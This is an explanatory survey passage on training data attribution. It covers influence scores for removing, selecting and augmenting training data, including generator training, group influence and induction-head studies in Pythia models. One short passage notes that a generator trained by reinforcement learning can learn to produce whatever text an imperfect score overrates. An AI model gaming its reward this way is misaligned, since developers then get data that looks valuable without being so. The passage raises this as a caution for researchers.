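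Goodfire, an interpretability company, subtracted the activations on the old model's refusals from those on the new model's harmful answers, and averaged the difference over 150 prompts. For each training pair, it then subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the average. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than when a gradient method or an AI judge chose which pairs to remove. However, both of those methods did better when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs. The ranking took 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient method.

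*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested fine-tuning data more broadly and found that, for most ordinary behaviours of OLMo models, no attribution method beat removing documents at random. For example, removing 10% of the documents did not make a model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, although fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words. Most general assistant-like behaviours appeared even after training on a narrow subset, such as coding problems alone. If almost any fine-tuning data can bring out a behaviour, there may be no small set of responsible examples to find.

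## Which training examples are worth augmenting?

Deleting examples and retraining shows which data a model needed, but choosing what to augment requires estimating what the model would gain from added data. Attribution scores can identify existing examples to copy or vary, and can estimate whether a newly written example will help before anyone trains on it.

### The procedure

1. Choose a target set of examples that represent the desired ability. Set aside a separate test set, preferably in another format.
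2. Train a model on the original data and estimate each training example's influence on the loss over the target set.
3. Select the examples to augment, avoiding ones that teach the same thing.
4. Make variants of them, such as copies, paraphrases, transformed images, or new examples written by a language model.
5. Score the variants and drop those with a harmful predicted effect.
6. Train again on the original data plus the remaining variants.
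7. Compare the result with a model trained on as many variants of randomly chosen examples, at the same total cost.

Variants need their own scores because changing an example's content can change its effect completely, as the sentence about Sydney showed. The procedure includes a random control because extra data may help regardless of which examples it comes from. The comparison also has to count the compute spent on scoring, which could have been used for more training. Most studies have tested only part of this procedure, usually without counting the scoring compute.

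### Augmenting only the hardest images

The idea predates its use on language models. *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling* (Kuchnik and Smith, 2018) studied how to avoid augmenting every image in a training set. Developers often add shifted, rotated or cropped copies of each image to teach a classifier to ignore such changes, but this can make the dataset many times larger.

They took the idea from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose decision boundary depends on only a few training points. If a point doesn't affect the boundary, a slightly altered copy of it probably won't either. To apply this to other classifiers, they scored each image in two ways, by its training loss and by its self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss:

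self-influence = ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

Both scores are high for images that the model fits poorly. Kuchnik and Smith then added transformed copies of the high-scoring images and retrained a logistic regression classifier on features from a neural network. The table shows test accuracy (%) on two-class versions of three image datasets, with copies shifted sideways or vertically.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Random 10% of images | Best method, 10% of images | All images |
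|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93.2 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 96.3 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| NORB (toys) | 87.3 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 89.7 |

Augmenting a well-chosen tenth of the images worked about as well as augmenting all of them. The comparison slightly favours the scores because it sets the best of several selection methods against the average result of random selection. The test set also contained shifted images, so the gains mostly reflect how well the classifier handles shifts.

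Choosing examples to augment by their influence worked little better than choosing them by training loss, which is easier to compute because it needs no Hessian. Recomputing the scores as the dataset grew made little difference. The scores before and after augmentation had rank correlations between 0.5 and 0.97, perhaps because most of the experiments changed only the final classifier and kept the neural network fixed.

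Self-influence scores aren't calculated for a particular ability, so they can't be used to identify which examples would improve it. In the one-parameter model that estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6, the self-influence scores are 4, 1 and 9. The number 6 scores highest because it is farthest from the mean, but giving it more weight would make the estimate worse for a query at 2. A mislabelled image could also score highly because the model fits it poorly.

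In *Learning Augmentation Network via Influence Functions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2020) used influence to decide how to transform images instead of which images to augment. They trained a second network to alter each training image. An influence function estimated how the altered image would change the classifier's validation loss, and they used the gradient of this estimate to train the second network to reduce that loss. To reduce computation, they calculated influence only through the classifier's last layer. Classifiers trained with this method generalised better than those trained with conventional augmentation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

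The choice of transformation can also have side effects. According to *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), augmented images influenced CIFAR-10 classifiers more than the originals did. Blending pairs of images, a popular technique, reduced ordinary errors but left the classifiers the most vulnerable to images altered to fool them. A test of augmentation should therefore measure more than the target ability.

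### Filtering generated questions

In *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, Yang, Malaviya and colleagues (2020) applied influence functions to synthetic text. Their method, G-DAUG, filters the new examples instead of choosing which examples to augment. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. They then trained another language model, RoBERTa, on the original questions and used it to score the generated ones.

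An influence function can score an example that the model has never trained on. The new example starts with a weight of zero, and adding it to n existing examples raises its weight to about 1/n, so the predicted change in validation loss is the influence score divided by n. Yang and colleagues dropped every question that was predicted to increase the loss. A separate method chose questions that together contained as many different words as possible.

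The next table gives average test scores on four commonsense benchmarks. Every method added the same number of synthetic questions.

| Synthetic questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.2 |
| Random selection | 75.6 |
| Influence filter | 75.8 |
| Most varied words | 75.8 |
| Influence filter, then most varied words | 76.2 |

Most of the gain came simply from adding generated questions. Selecting them by influence added only 0.2 points, no more than selecting them by the number of different words, although combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

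The filter looked much stronger in one experiment. On a medium-sized version of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy was 74.4% with filtered questions, 71.7% with the same number of random ones, and 73.1% with the whole pool, which was three times as large. But on the main WinoGrande test, which combines results for several training set sizes, the filter and random selection both scored 70.9. Yang and colleagues also ran every experiment ten times and kept the model with the best validation result. The filter had already used validation data to choose the questions, so validation results could overstate its benefit.

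The order of training also mattered. On a larger version of WinoGrande, mixing the synthetic questions with the original ones did not improve accuracy, but training on the synthetic questions first and the original ones afterwards raised it by 1.8 points. Training on the original data last may correct errors learned from the synthetic data. However, the filter's formula estimates the effect of adding a question to the mixture, which differs slightly from the effect of adding it to the first stage of training.

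Correct answers made the generated questions much more useful for training. Human annotators answered 1,027 of the questions and edited the answer choices for about half of them. Adding only these questions gave about the same accuracy on one benchmark as G-DAUG did with roughly fifty times as many. For a small dataset, correcting generated examples may therefore be a better use of resources than scoring more of them.

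### Training the generator to write helpful examples

A filter can only choose from what the generator happens to write. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, used influence to change the generator itself. The method works as follows:

1. A teacher model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, writes about 10,000 instructions and answers, using existing examples as prompts.
2. A student model takes one training step on each new example separately. The fall in its loss on a reference set is the example's influence.
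3. Each helpful instruction forms a pair with a harmful one that the teacher wrote from the same prompt. This gave 6,792 pairs.
4. The teacher trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to write the preferred instruction and less likely to write the other.
5. The updated teacher writes 10,000 new examples, and the student trains on them.

The teacher became more likely to ask for complex, specific writing, such as a script for a recycling announcement, and less likely to ask for simple translations or a 100-word explanation of artificial intelligence.

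The next table compares ways of producing the data for an 8-billion-parameter student. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, is how often an AI judge preferred the student's answers to those of a student trained on data from the unmodified teacher. MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of 10.

| Source of the training data | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified teacher | 50.0% | 6.49 |
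| Unmodified teacher, prompted with the most influential half of its examples | 50.6% | 6.62 |
| Teacher trained on the student's loss on each example | 52.3% | 6.66 |
| Teacher trained on an AI judge's ratings | 53.4% | 6.73 |
| Teacher trained on influence | 54.9% | 6.90 |
| Teacher trained on influence, two rounds | 56.8% | 7.09 |
| GPT-4o as the teacher | 55.0% | 5.92 |

The second row is the closest to ordinary augmentation, because it creates new examples by imitating influential ones. It hardly raised the win rate, and it lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 62.4% to 60.7%. An example can be influential for many reasons, so a model that imitates it may copy the wrong features. Training the teacher worked much better, perhaps because the pairs also include harmful examples, which teach it what to avoid.

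Choosing examples by influence scored 1.5 points higher than choosing them by an AI judge's ratings, which is a small difference for an automatic evaluation. The extra work added an average of 5.8 seconds per training example, or about 16 hours for 10,000 examples without parallel processing.

Several methods from 2026 train the generator with reinforcement learning, giving it a numerical reward for each output. In *Optimsyn* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics that describe what a good training example should contain. A separate teacher model follows the rubric to write a question and answer. If the pair passes automatic checks for format, safety and triviality, the rubric writer's reward is the pair's estimated influence on the target model, which is calculated to account for that model's optimiser. If the pair fails, the rubric writer receives a penalty.

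*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) addresses a problem with such rewards. The developer cares about the effect of a whole dataset, but giving one reward per dataset could require thousands of times more compute for training. The paper's method traces each example's exact influence through the training process and uses it as that example's reward. Under certain assumptions, this updates the generator in nearly the same way as rewarding the whole dataset would.

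*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) applies the idea to pretraining text, which a generator rephrases or reformats. The method estimates influence by training the model for one step on the reference set and measuring how far the loss on each synthetic text falls. Li and colleagues used the opposite order, but the two give nearly the same answer for a small step of gradient descent because both depend on the dot product of the same two gradients. Training on the reference set first is much faster because one step is enough to score any number of texts. The generator also receives rewards for quality and for faithfulness to the source document. The faithfulness reward keeps it from filling the text with its own knowledge.

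Such checks matter more for training a generator than for filtering. A filter applies an imperfect score to a fixed set of texts, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new texts with higher scores. If the score is too high for some kind of text, the generator can learn to produce that kind.

### Past contribution and future value

Matlin and colleagues argue against giving the most weight to the examples that contributed most in the past. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it gets two independent steps right. At first it has a 5% chance of getting step A right and a 20% chance of getting step B right, so it answers 1% of questions correctly. Training on texts about step A then raises the chance for that step to 95%, and the model answers 19% correctly. All of the improvement came from texts about step A, but more training on them would help little because the model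 already gets that step right 95% of the time.

| Stage of training | Gain from perfecting step A | Gain from raising step B from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning step A | 19 points | 1.5 points |
| After learning step A | 1 point | 28.5 points |

Texts about step B become 19 times as valuable because the model has learned step A. A developer who removed each group of texts in turn and retrained the model would find that the texts about step A mattered most. The developer might then add more texts about step A, even though these would no longer help.

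Matlin and colleagues define the value of a data change relative to the current checkpoint, the rest of the training mixture and the remaining training budget. The *Montessori-Instruct* experiments show the dependence on the checkpoint, since the share of examples in the student's next batch that had a positive one-step influence fell as the student trained.

One-step scores partly solve the problem because they measure what the current model would gain. MATES, a method for selecting pretraining data, measures the effect of training the model for one step on each text in a sample, then trains a small model to predict that effect for other texts. It updates the predictions as different texts become useful to the main model. Looking only a few steps ahead also reduces the errors that build up when a method follows a change through a long training run.

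A short look-ahead undervalues texts that prepare the model for later learning. Before the model learns step A, texts about step B score close to zero, even though the model will need them later. A text that teaches a prerequisite may also look useless until the model has learned everything else the task requires.

Copying also has diminishing returns. Matlin and colleagues point to pretraining experiments with limited web data and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Carefully filtered text gave better results at first, but unfiltered text overtook it once models had trained on the filtered text too many times. Paraphrases might delay this if they add something new, which is one reason to score them separately.

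Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to discover properties of useful data instead of a list of useful documents. A property such as "shows the intermediate steps" can guide the choice of new data for other runs, while a ranking of documents applies to the run that produced it. Even if adding data with that property improves the model, the new texts could have helped for a different reason.

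### Why the top examples can make a poor set

Augmentation usually adds thousands of examples at once, and summing their separate scores does not account for redundancy among them. Kuchnik and Smith recognised this problem for identical images.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) derive a correction in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. Let Q be the query loss and uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ), where H is the Hessian of the training loss.

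1. Adding a set of examples to n existing ones moves the parameters by about δ = −(1/n) Σ uᵢ.
2. An ordinary influence function assumes that Q changes in a straight line, by ∇Qᵀδ. Adding the curvature of Q gives ∇Qᵀδ + ½δᵀH_Qδ, where H_Q is the Hessian of the query loss.
3. Substituting δ gives

predicted change = −(1/n) Σᵢ ∇Qᵀuᵢ + (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀH_Quⱼ

The first sum adds up the ordinary scores. The double sum contains one term for each example by itself and two for each pair, so a pair contributes uᵢᵀH_Quⱼ/n² in total. When both examples move the model in the same direction, this contribution is usually positive and so reduces the predicted fall in loss.

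For example, the model that estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6 gives 3, and its query loss at 2 is 0.5. Adding either 1 or 1.1 to the data moves the estimate towards 2.

| Numbers added | Ordinary scores | With the correction | True change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.667 | −0.444 | −0.375 |
| 1.1 | −0.633 | −0.433 | −0.362 |
| 1 and 1.1 | −1.300 | −0.455 | −0.476 |

The ordinary scores predict that adding both numbers will lower the loss by 1.3, to an impossible −0.8. With the correction, the predicted benefit of adding 1.1 after 1 is about 0.01, compared with a true benefit of 0.10. The correction slightly overstates the redundancy because it still doesn't account for how the new data change the curvature of the training loss.

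Heo and colleagues also work out the pairwise term for a two-class logistic regression. It is proportional to

(pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b) × similarity of the inputs

where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is the true label, either 0 or 1. If two similar examples both have p = 0.6 and y = 1, the product of the first two factors is 0.16, so the examples are partly redundant. If one of them has y = 0 instead, the product is −0.24, and the two help more together than their separate scores suggest. For augmentation, this implies that a small edit which changes the correct answer could be worth more than another paraphrase with the same answer.

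The method builds a set one example at a time, each time adding the example with the largest predicted benefit after subtracting its overlap with those already chosen. In retraining checks on six small models, with groups of similar examples, subtracting the overlap improved the rank correlation between predicted and true effects by up to 0.67.

### When influence selection did worse than random

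Heo and colleagues then selected instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on a small random subset so they could compute gradients. For each of seven tasks, they chose 13,534 examples, or 5% of a pool of about 270,000, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The comparison included LESS, an earlier method that ranks examples by the cosine similarity between their compressed gradients and those of the target task. It also included two methods based on text representations. The table shows test scores averaged over five seeds. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems.

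| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary influence scores | 19.4 | 20.6 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ (the model's internal activity) | 58.4 | 24.7 | 61.1 |
| NV-Embed (text embeddings) | 58.0 | 8.4 | 61.8 |
| Influence with the pairwise correction | 52.7 | 30.9 | 66.9 |

Ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks. Corrected scores computed from the same gradients beat random selection on all seven, which is good evidence that redundancy caused much of the failure. Heo and colleagues showed how redundancy can do this in an experiment with small image classifiers. When they used ordinary scores to select only a few images, nearly all came from a handful of classes, so the classifier had little chance to learn the others.

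The result for LESS depends heavily on one task, AQuA. AQuA questions have five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20%. A score of 8.8% suggests the model often failed to answer in the required form. Without AQuA, LESS averages 69.9 and random selection 69.4, while ordinary influence averages 63.4.

On GSM8K, however, simply finding similar text worked better than the corrected method. Heo and colleagues suggest that this is because the problems are short and much alike, so near-identical training examples are useful.

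These experiments test selection, which is a harsher setting than augmentation. If a selected set leaves out a topic, the model gets no fine-tuning data about it, whereas adding variants to a dataset keeps the original examples that cover it. Redundant variants are therefore more likely to waste compute than to remove an ability, unless they vastly outnumber the other examples.

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) learned the effects of groups of examples from actual training runs. They fine-tuned the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of 10,000 sets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on other examples. They then trained a small text encoder to predict which of two sets would give the lower loss. The encoder combines the examples in a set using weights that add to 1, so a second copy of an example less than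 doubles its contribution.

On four instruction datasets, this method averaged an LDS of 0.26, compared with 0.18 for LoGra and 0.16 for LESS. Once trained, it was nearly a hundred times faster than gradient methods. But the 10,000 fine-tuning runs are worthwhile only for a developer who will reuse the encoder many times.

### Choosing examples of reasoning

In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) used influence to find worked maths solutions that were harmful to train on. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small curated dataset, and compared its answers to 500 problems before and after fine-tuning. They then looked for training examples that strongly supported the answers that had changed from right to wrong, but did little to support those that had changed from wrong to right.

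The model retrained after removing 10% of the data on this basis solved 81.1% of GSM8K problems. Removing a random 10% gave 78.4%, and a simple filter based on how well the original model predicted each solution gave 80.5%. On a harder competition test, the first model produced 37 correct answers in 320 attempts, compared with 35 after random removal. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

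Separating the problems that improved from those that got worse would also be useful for augmentation, because an example can help with one group and harm the other, and an average over both would hide this. A developer could then copy examples that support the improvements and repair those that cause new mistakes. Humane and colleagues tested only removal, so it is still unknown whether the same scores can guide copying.

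### Can a small model choose data for a larger one?

Scoring data with a small model would save a lot of compute. Matlin and colleagues cite *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, as evidence that training data influence small and large models in similar ways. The *Montessori-Instruct* experiments also support this approach. A teacher model was trained on the preferences of a 1.1-billion-parameter student. Four other students with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from different model families, then performed better when trained on this teacher's data than on the unmodified teacher's data.

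Other results are less encouraging. When Humane and colleagues used the Llama scores to choose data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, no selection method, including random removal, was consistently better than the others. Ruis and colleagues found almost no correlation between document scores from models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scores from separate runs of the same arithmetic model also hardly agreed.

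These findings can be consistent if broad preferences transfer better than exact rankings. The teacher in *Montessori-Instruct* learned from thousands of comparisons to write more complex instructions, which could help many student models. A ranking of individual documents also contains details specific to one model and one run. It is therefore safer to use a small model to choose what kind of example to add than to choose which documents to copy.

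### Comparing methods at equal cost

Even a selection method that beats random choice may not be worth using, because scoring the examples takes compute. If scoring takes 2,000 GPU-hours and training takes 10,000, random choice should get 12,000 hours for training, which could cover 20% more data. A comparison that gives both methods the same number of examples ignores the compute used for scoring.

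Matlin and colleagues propose a test that counts all of this compute. They say their position fails if rules derived from attribution do not beat selection methods that need less compute, on new data and at equal total compute. Those methods include quality classifiers and filters based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Matlin and colleagues suggest running the comparison on open testbeds, including DATE-LM, a benchmark for attribution methods on language models.

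They give an example of such a test:

1. Train a model with 410 million or 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and compute influence scores.
2. Look for a property that distinguishes influential text, check it in short training runs, and build a classifier that recognises it.
3. Use the classifier to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate pool, without computing any new influence scores.
4. Train a new 1-billion-parameter model on the chosen text with at least three random seeds.
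5. Train competing models on text chosen by cheaper methods, and let them spend the compute saved on more training or on testing other data mixtures.

The attribution rule succeeds if it does significantly better than the best competitor on new tasks that test the same ability. Accuracy on other abilities may fall by at most half a percentage point, and perplexity on general text may rise by at most 1%. If the rule fails to beat the best competitor for two target abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted for models of that size.

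They have not run this test. A failure could be due to either the property or the influence scores, so they suggest retraining small models to check the scores before abandoning the property. The test is also demanding because it counts all the effort of discovering a rule against one training run, although a developer could reuse a successful rule for many models.

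## Can patterns in influential text be turned into new training data?

Matlin and colleagues suggest finding a property that influential texts share and using it to choose new data. Chen, Luo and Pan (*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 2026) tried something similar with induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. They found the training texts that most helped these heads form, had a language model describe the patterns in those texts, and generated new texts from the descriptions.

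### Attribution for a single attention head

The method is an ordinary influence function with two changes. The gradients and the Hessian cover only the parameters of one internal unit, and the query quantity f measures how well that unit performs its role. A larger f is better, so a positive score means the example is helpful.

For the smallest model they used, Pythia-14M, the calculation works like this:

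1. **Find an induction head.** Give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, measure how much attention a head pays to the token that came next in the first copy. The average is the head's induction score, between 0 and 1.
2. **Find when it forms.** The strongest head's score started near 0.1 and rose to 0.4–0.5 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The method scores all 1,024,000 training examples from those steps.
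3. **Select its parameters.** The head's query and key matrices determine where it looks, and its value and output matrices determine what it adds to the prediction. Together they hold about 16,000 of the model's 14 million parameters.
4. **Measure copying.** In the sequence A B C D A B, the earlier B came just before C, so an induction head should now predict C. The measure f is how much the head's output directly raises the model's raw score for C, added up over all such positions and averaged over many random sequences.
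5. **Compute the scores.** Use EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian for the query and key matrices together, and for the value and output matrices separately. Then add up the three scores.

Because the tokens in step 4 are random, the gradient reflects copying in general rather than particular words. It also matters that f includes what the head copies. When Chen, Luo and Pan measured only where the head attends, the examples they selected had a weaker effect.

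The score leaves out indirect effects. For example, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records which token came before each one. Text that improves the previous-token head should also help the induction head, but this doesn't count towards the induction head's score. The researchers scored previous-token heads separately.

### Masking and duplicating examples

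To test the scores, Chen, Luo and Pan trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In some runs, they masked the gradients of the most helpful 10% of examples in the window, so those examples no longer changed the model. In others, they inserted second copies of about as many examples shortly before the head's main rise. They did the same with random examples in control runs.

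Masking the helpful examples delayed or weakened the induction heads at all four model sizes, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Random examples had little effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar. On the 14M model, the researchers also switched the induction head off and measured how far the raw score of the correct token fell. The size of this drop ranked the runs in the same order as the induction score, so the induction score reflects what the head contributes to predictions.

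However, the runs eventually converged to similar induction scores, so the selected examples changed how quickly the head formed much more than how strong it became. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that induction heads come from the training data as a whole. In the 14M model, the induction score kept rising even when they masked a random 95% of the examples in part of the window.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, found more lasting differences in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. They estimated how extra weight on each training token would affect each of the model's 16 attention heads, using covariances over nearby versions of the model, much as Bayesian influence functions do. One pattern in these estimates picked out tokens that continue a repeated sequence. They then trained new models with different weights on those tokens. Induction heads hardly formed when the weight was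 zero. When it was four, they formed earlier and scored higher, and there were often three instead of one or two.

The two studies' results probably differ because one made a larger change to training. Masking a tenth of the examples for about a thousand steps leaves plenty of repetition in the remaining text, while giving repeated patterns no weight from the start removes most of it.

### Repetitive and meaningless text

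Many of the most helpful examples for the 14M model are barely readable. One is an XML file of colour settings, in which a long and nearly identical code follows each colour's name. Another is a list of university courses that repeats the same long web link. Others include computer code, a mathematics question full of LaTeX, and "Aczg" repeated over and over. In such text, copying whatever followed the last occurrence of a token usually predicts the next token correctly, so an induction head lowers the loss many times in one passage. A filter for well-written text could easily remove these examples.

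Induction heads continue repeated sequences, so it is not surprising that repetition helps them form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that their formation depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens repeat and how reliably the first token predicts the second. To test whether influence scores add anything to this, Chen, Luo and Pan compared their selected examples with others matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). The examples selected by influence still worked better, so the scores capture something that these simple measures do not.

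Among the examples with positive scores, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. The three strongest induction heads in the 14M model shared many of their top examples with each other, but far fewer with three other heads. Duplicating or masking the examples selected for one induction head changed the other induction heads too.

The heads in the 160M model responded less uniformly to an intervention. Some weakened while others strengthened, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. A researcher who tracks only one head in a larger model could therefore miss another head taking over its function.

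### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to improve later predictions without changing its parameters. Researchers have long suspected that it depends on induction heads, because both appear at about the same time in training. Chen, Luo and Pan measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50. If these losses are 4 and 5, the result is −1. A more negative number means the model benefits more from context. Masking the helpful examples made in-context learning worse, and duplicating them improved it.

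This is stronger evidence than two curves rising together in ordinary training, because the experimenters caused the change. But they did so by changing the training text, which affects the whole model. Repetitive text may also teach other components to use context, and Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge possible hidden confounders. Copying also directly improves the score, because encyclopaedia articles repeat names. A better induction head therefore lowers the loss on later tokens even if the model is no better at learning a new task from examples.

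Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested the effect of adding short sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. This produced broader induction activity in the two smaller models, but did not consistently improve performance on tasks with worked examples in the prompt. On a set of simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, the 1B model trained only on natural text did best.

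They then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. Performance on the simple tasks fell by 19.5% in the 1B model trained only on natural text, compared with 14.5% in the one trained with repeated sequences. Synthetic data can therefore produce heads that pass an induction test without making the model depend on them as much. To separate copying from other in-context learning, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) instead suppresses copying, using training text in which continuing a repeated pattern gives the wrong next token.

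### From patterns to Python scripts

Chen, Luo and Pan turned the influential text into new training data in four steps:

1. Take the 2,000 examples with the highest scores for the 14M model.
2. Ask a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to ignore their subject matter and describe their structure. Each description consists of a fixed template, the fields that vary, and rules for filling them in. This produced about 900 different patterns.
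3. Ask DeepSeek-V3 to write a Python function that generates text for each pattern.
4. Run the functions and insert the new texts into training at about the time when the head starts to form.

For example, a template for the colour settings could keep the layout and the long code fixed while varying the colour names. Once written, the functions can produce any amount of text without further scoring or calls to a language model.

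The researchers inserted 100,000 synthetic texts into the training data for the 14M model, 20,000 each for the 31M and 70M models, and 10,000 for the 160M model. The table gives the induction scores at the end of the window.

| Model | Source of the patterns | Baseline | With synthetic text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
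| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

The scores rose at every size, but these figures have no error bars. They also show only how far the heads had developed by the end of the window. If these runs converge later, as the runs with masked or duplicated examples did, the differences will mostly disappear.

The 160M model benefited more from the 14M model's patterns than from its own. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every size, so a developer could find them with a small model. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that batch size and training sequence length predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. But if the same patterns matter at every size, the 160M model's own patterns should have worked about as well. They may have done worse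 because its scores were noisier or because DeepSeek-V3 happened to extract less useful templates.

The experiment also lacks a simple control. Researchers already knew that induction heads learn from repetition, so a developer could, without computing any influence scores, write a short script that repeats random strings. Chen, Luo and Pan compared their synthetic texts with natural ones, but not with the output of such a script.

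In the three models checked for side effects, loss on Wikipedia text and on factual questions stayed close to the baseline, so the added data did not visibly harm or improve general performance.

### Natural and synthetic text in different amounts

On the 14M model, Chen, Luo and Pan also compared synthetic texts with copies of the most influential natural ones, inserting 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 of each. Synthetic texts sped up the induction head's development more with up to 50,000 insertions, but natural texts did better at 100,000.

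Their explanation is that every synthetic text is a clean example of a useful pattern, whereas natural examples also contain unrelated material. But with only about 900 patterns, 100,000 synthetic texts include an average of about 110 versions of each, so the later ones add little. Natural texts vary more in wording and structure. This is plausible, but testing it would require generating the same number of texts from more patterns.

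Natural text worked better when spread over training steps 900 to 1,400 than when inserted all at once at step 900. Spreading also helped with smaller amounts of synthetic text, but not with the largest, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Changing which rule a model learns

New examples can have a more lasting effect when the original data leave open which rule a model should learn. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly formed. A model could check that every bracket closes properly, or only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both rules fit the training data, which had no strings on which they give different answers, such as `))((`. Testing a trained model on such strings shows which rule it has learned.

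Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner prefers the less complex of two solutions that fit equally well. Wang and Murfet therefore estimated how extra weight on each training string would change the complexity of each solution. Two kinds of string stood out, and they generated more of both:

- **Almost nested:** a correct string with two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`. Extra weight on these should make the nesting rule more complex.
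- **Almost equal:** a badly ordered string whose counts differ by two, such as `))((((`. Extra weight on these should make the counting rule more complex.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so the new data don't directly show the model which rule is right. The next table shows the results for 100 newly trained models per dataset. A model scores close to 1 if it follows the nesting rule and close to 0 if it only counts.

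| Training data | Average accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

Both changes had the predicted effect on behaviour, and the almost-nested strings pushed every model towards counting. But the almost-equal strings, which were meant to make the counting rule more complex, made both rules less complex, especially the nesting rule. So new data can have the intended effect even when the explanation that led to them is wrong.

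### Does it matter when the text appears?

In the Pythia models, the texts that helped induction heads were spread evenly over the window, with no burst before the sudden rise in the induction score. To test whether texts from some periods were more useful than others, Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the high-influence examples in steps 1,400–1,500 of the 14M run with high-influence examples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. All three replacements raised the induction score more than random examples did. The researchers suggest that the model learns steadily from repetition until the head appears, and that influential examples make it appear sooner.

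This seems to conflict with the retraining experiment by Lee, Smith and colleagues on a 3-million-parameter transformer, but the two experiments varied different things. Lee, Smith and colleagues gave induction tokens extra weight for 500 steps at different times in training, which delayed the heads or kept them unstable if those steps came within the first 1,500. Chen, Luo and Pan changed which part of the corpus the examples came from, but always trained on them while the head was forming. Both results can be right if examples from different parts of the corpus are interchangeable but help the model only at certain stages of training.

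Wang and Murfet's results don't rule this out either. Their extra weighting began at the first step and still made the heads form sooner, perhaps because it continued into the period when it helps.

The checkpoint used for scoring may matter as well. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) computed the same kind of influence scores with a 350-million-parameter model and used them to choose the early training data for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They computed one set of scores while the smaller model was learning to match repeated tokens and another at the end of its training. After 1.2 billion tokens, the larger model had a loss of 3.796 with data chosen by the first set and 3.822 with data chosen by the second. The first set gave the lower loss in all six subject areas, but there was only one run for each set.

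Once an induction head has formed, the examples that helped build it probably produce only small gradients, as do examples of facts the model learned early.

### Does a faster start lead to a better model?

Many methods of adding useful data may only make a model learn sooner. In experiments in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), training more often on selected examples made the model learn tokens earlier, but did not make individual learning events much stronger. Learning sooner saves compute if training stops early, but the advantage can disappear in a longer run.

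This happened with induction heads in Fittschen, Messner and colleagues' *What Survives the Reset* (2026). They first trained 127-million-parameter models on a small corpus, reset everything tied to that corpus's vocabulary, and then pretrained them on English. When the small corpus was also in English, the models' perplexity after 10 million words of pretraining was 45% lower than that of models without the first stage, but after 300 million words it was only about 1% lower.

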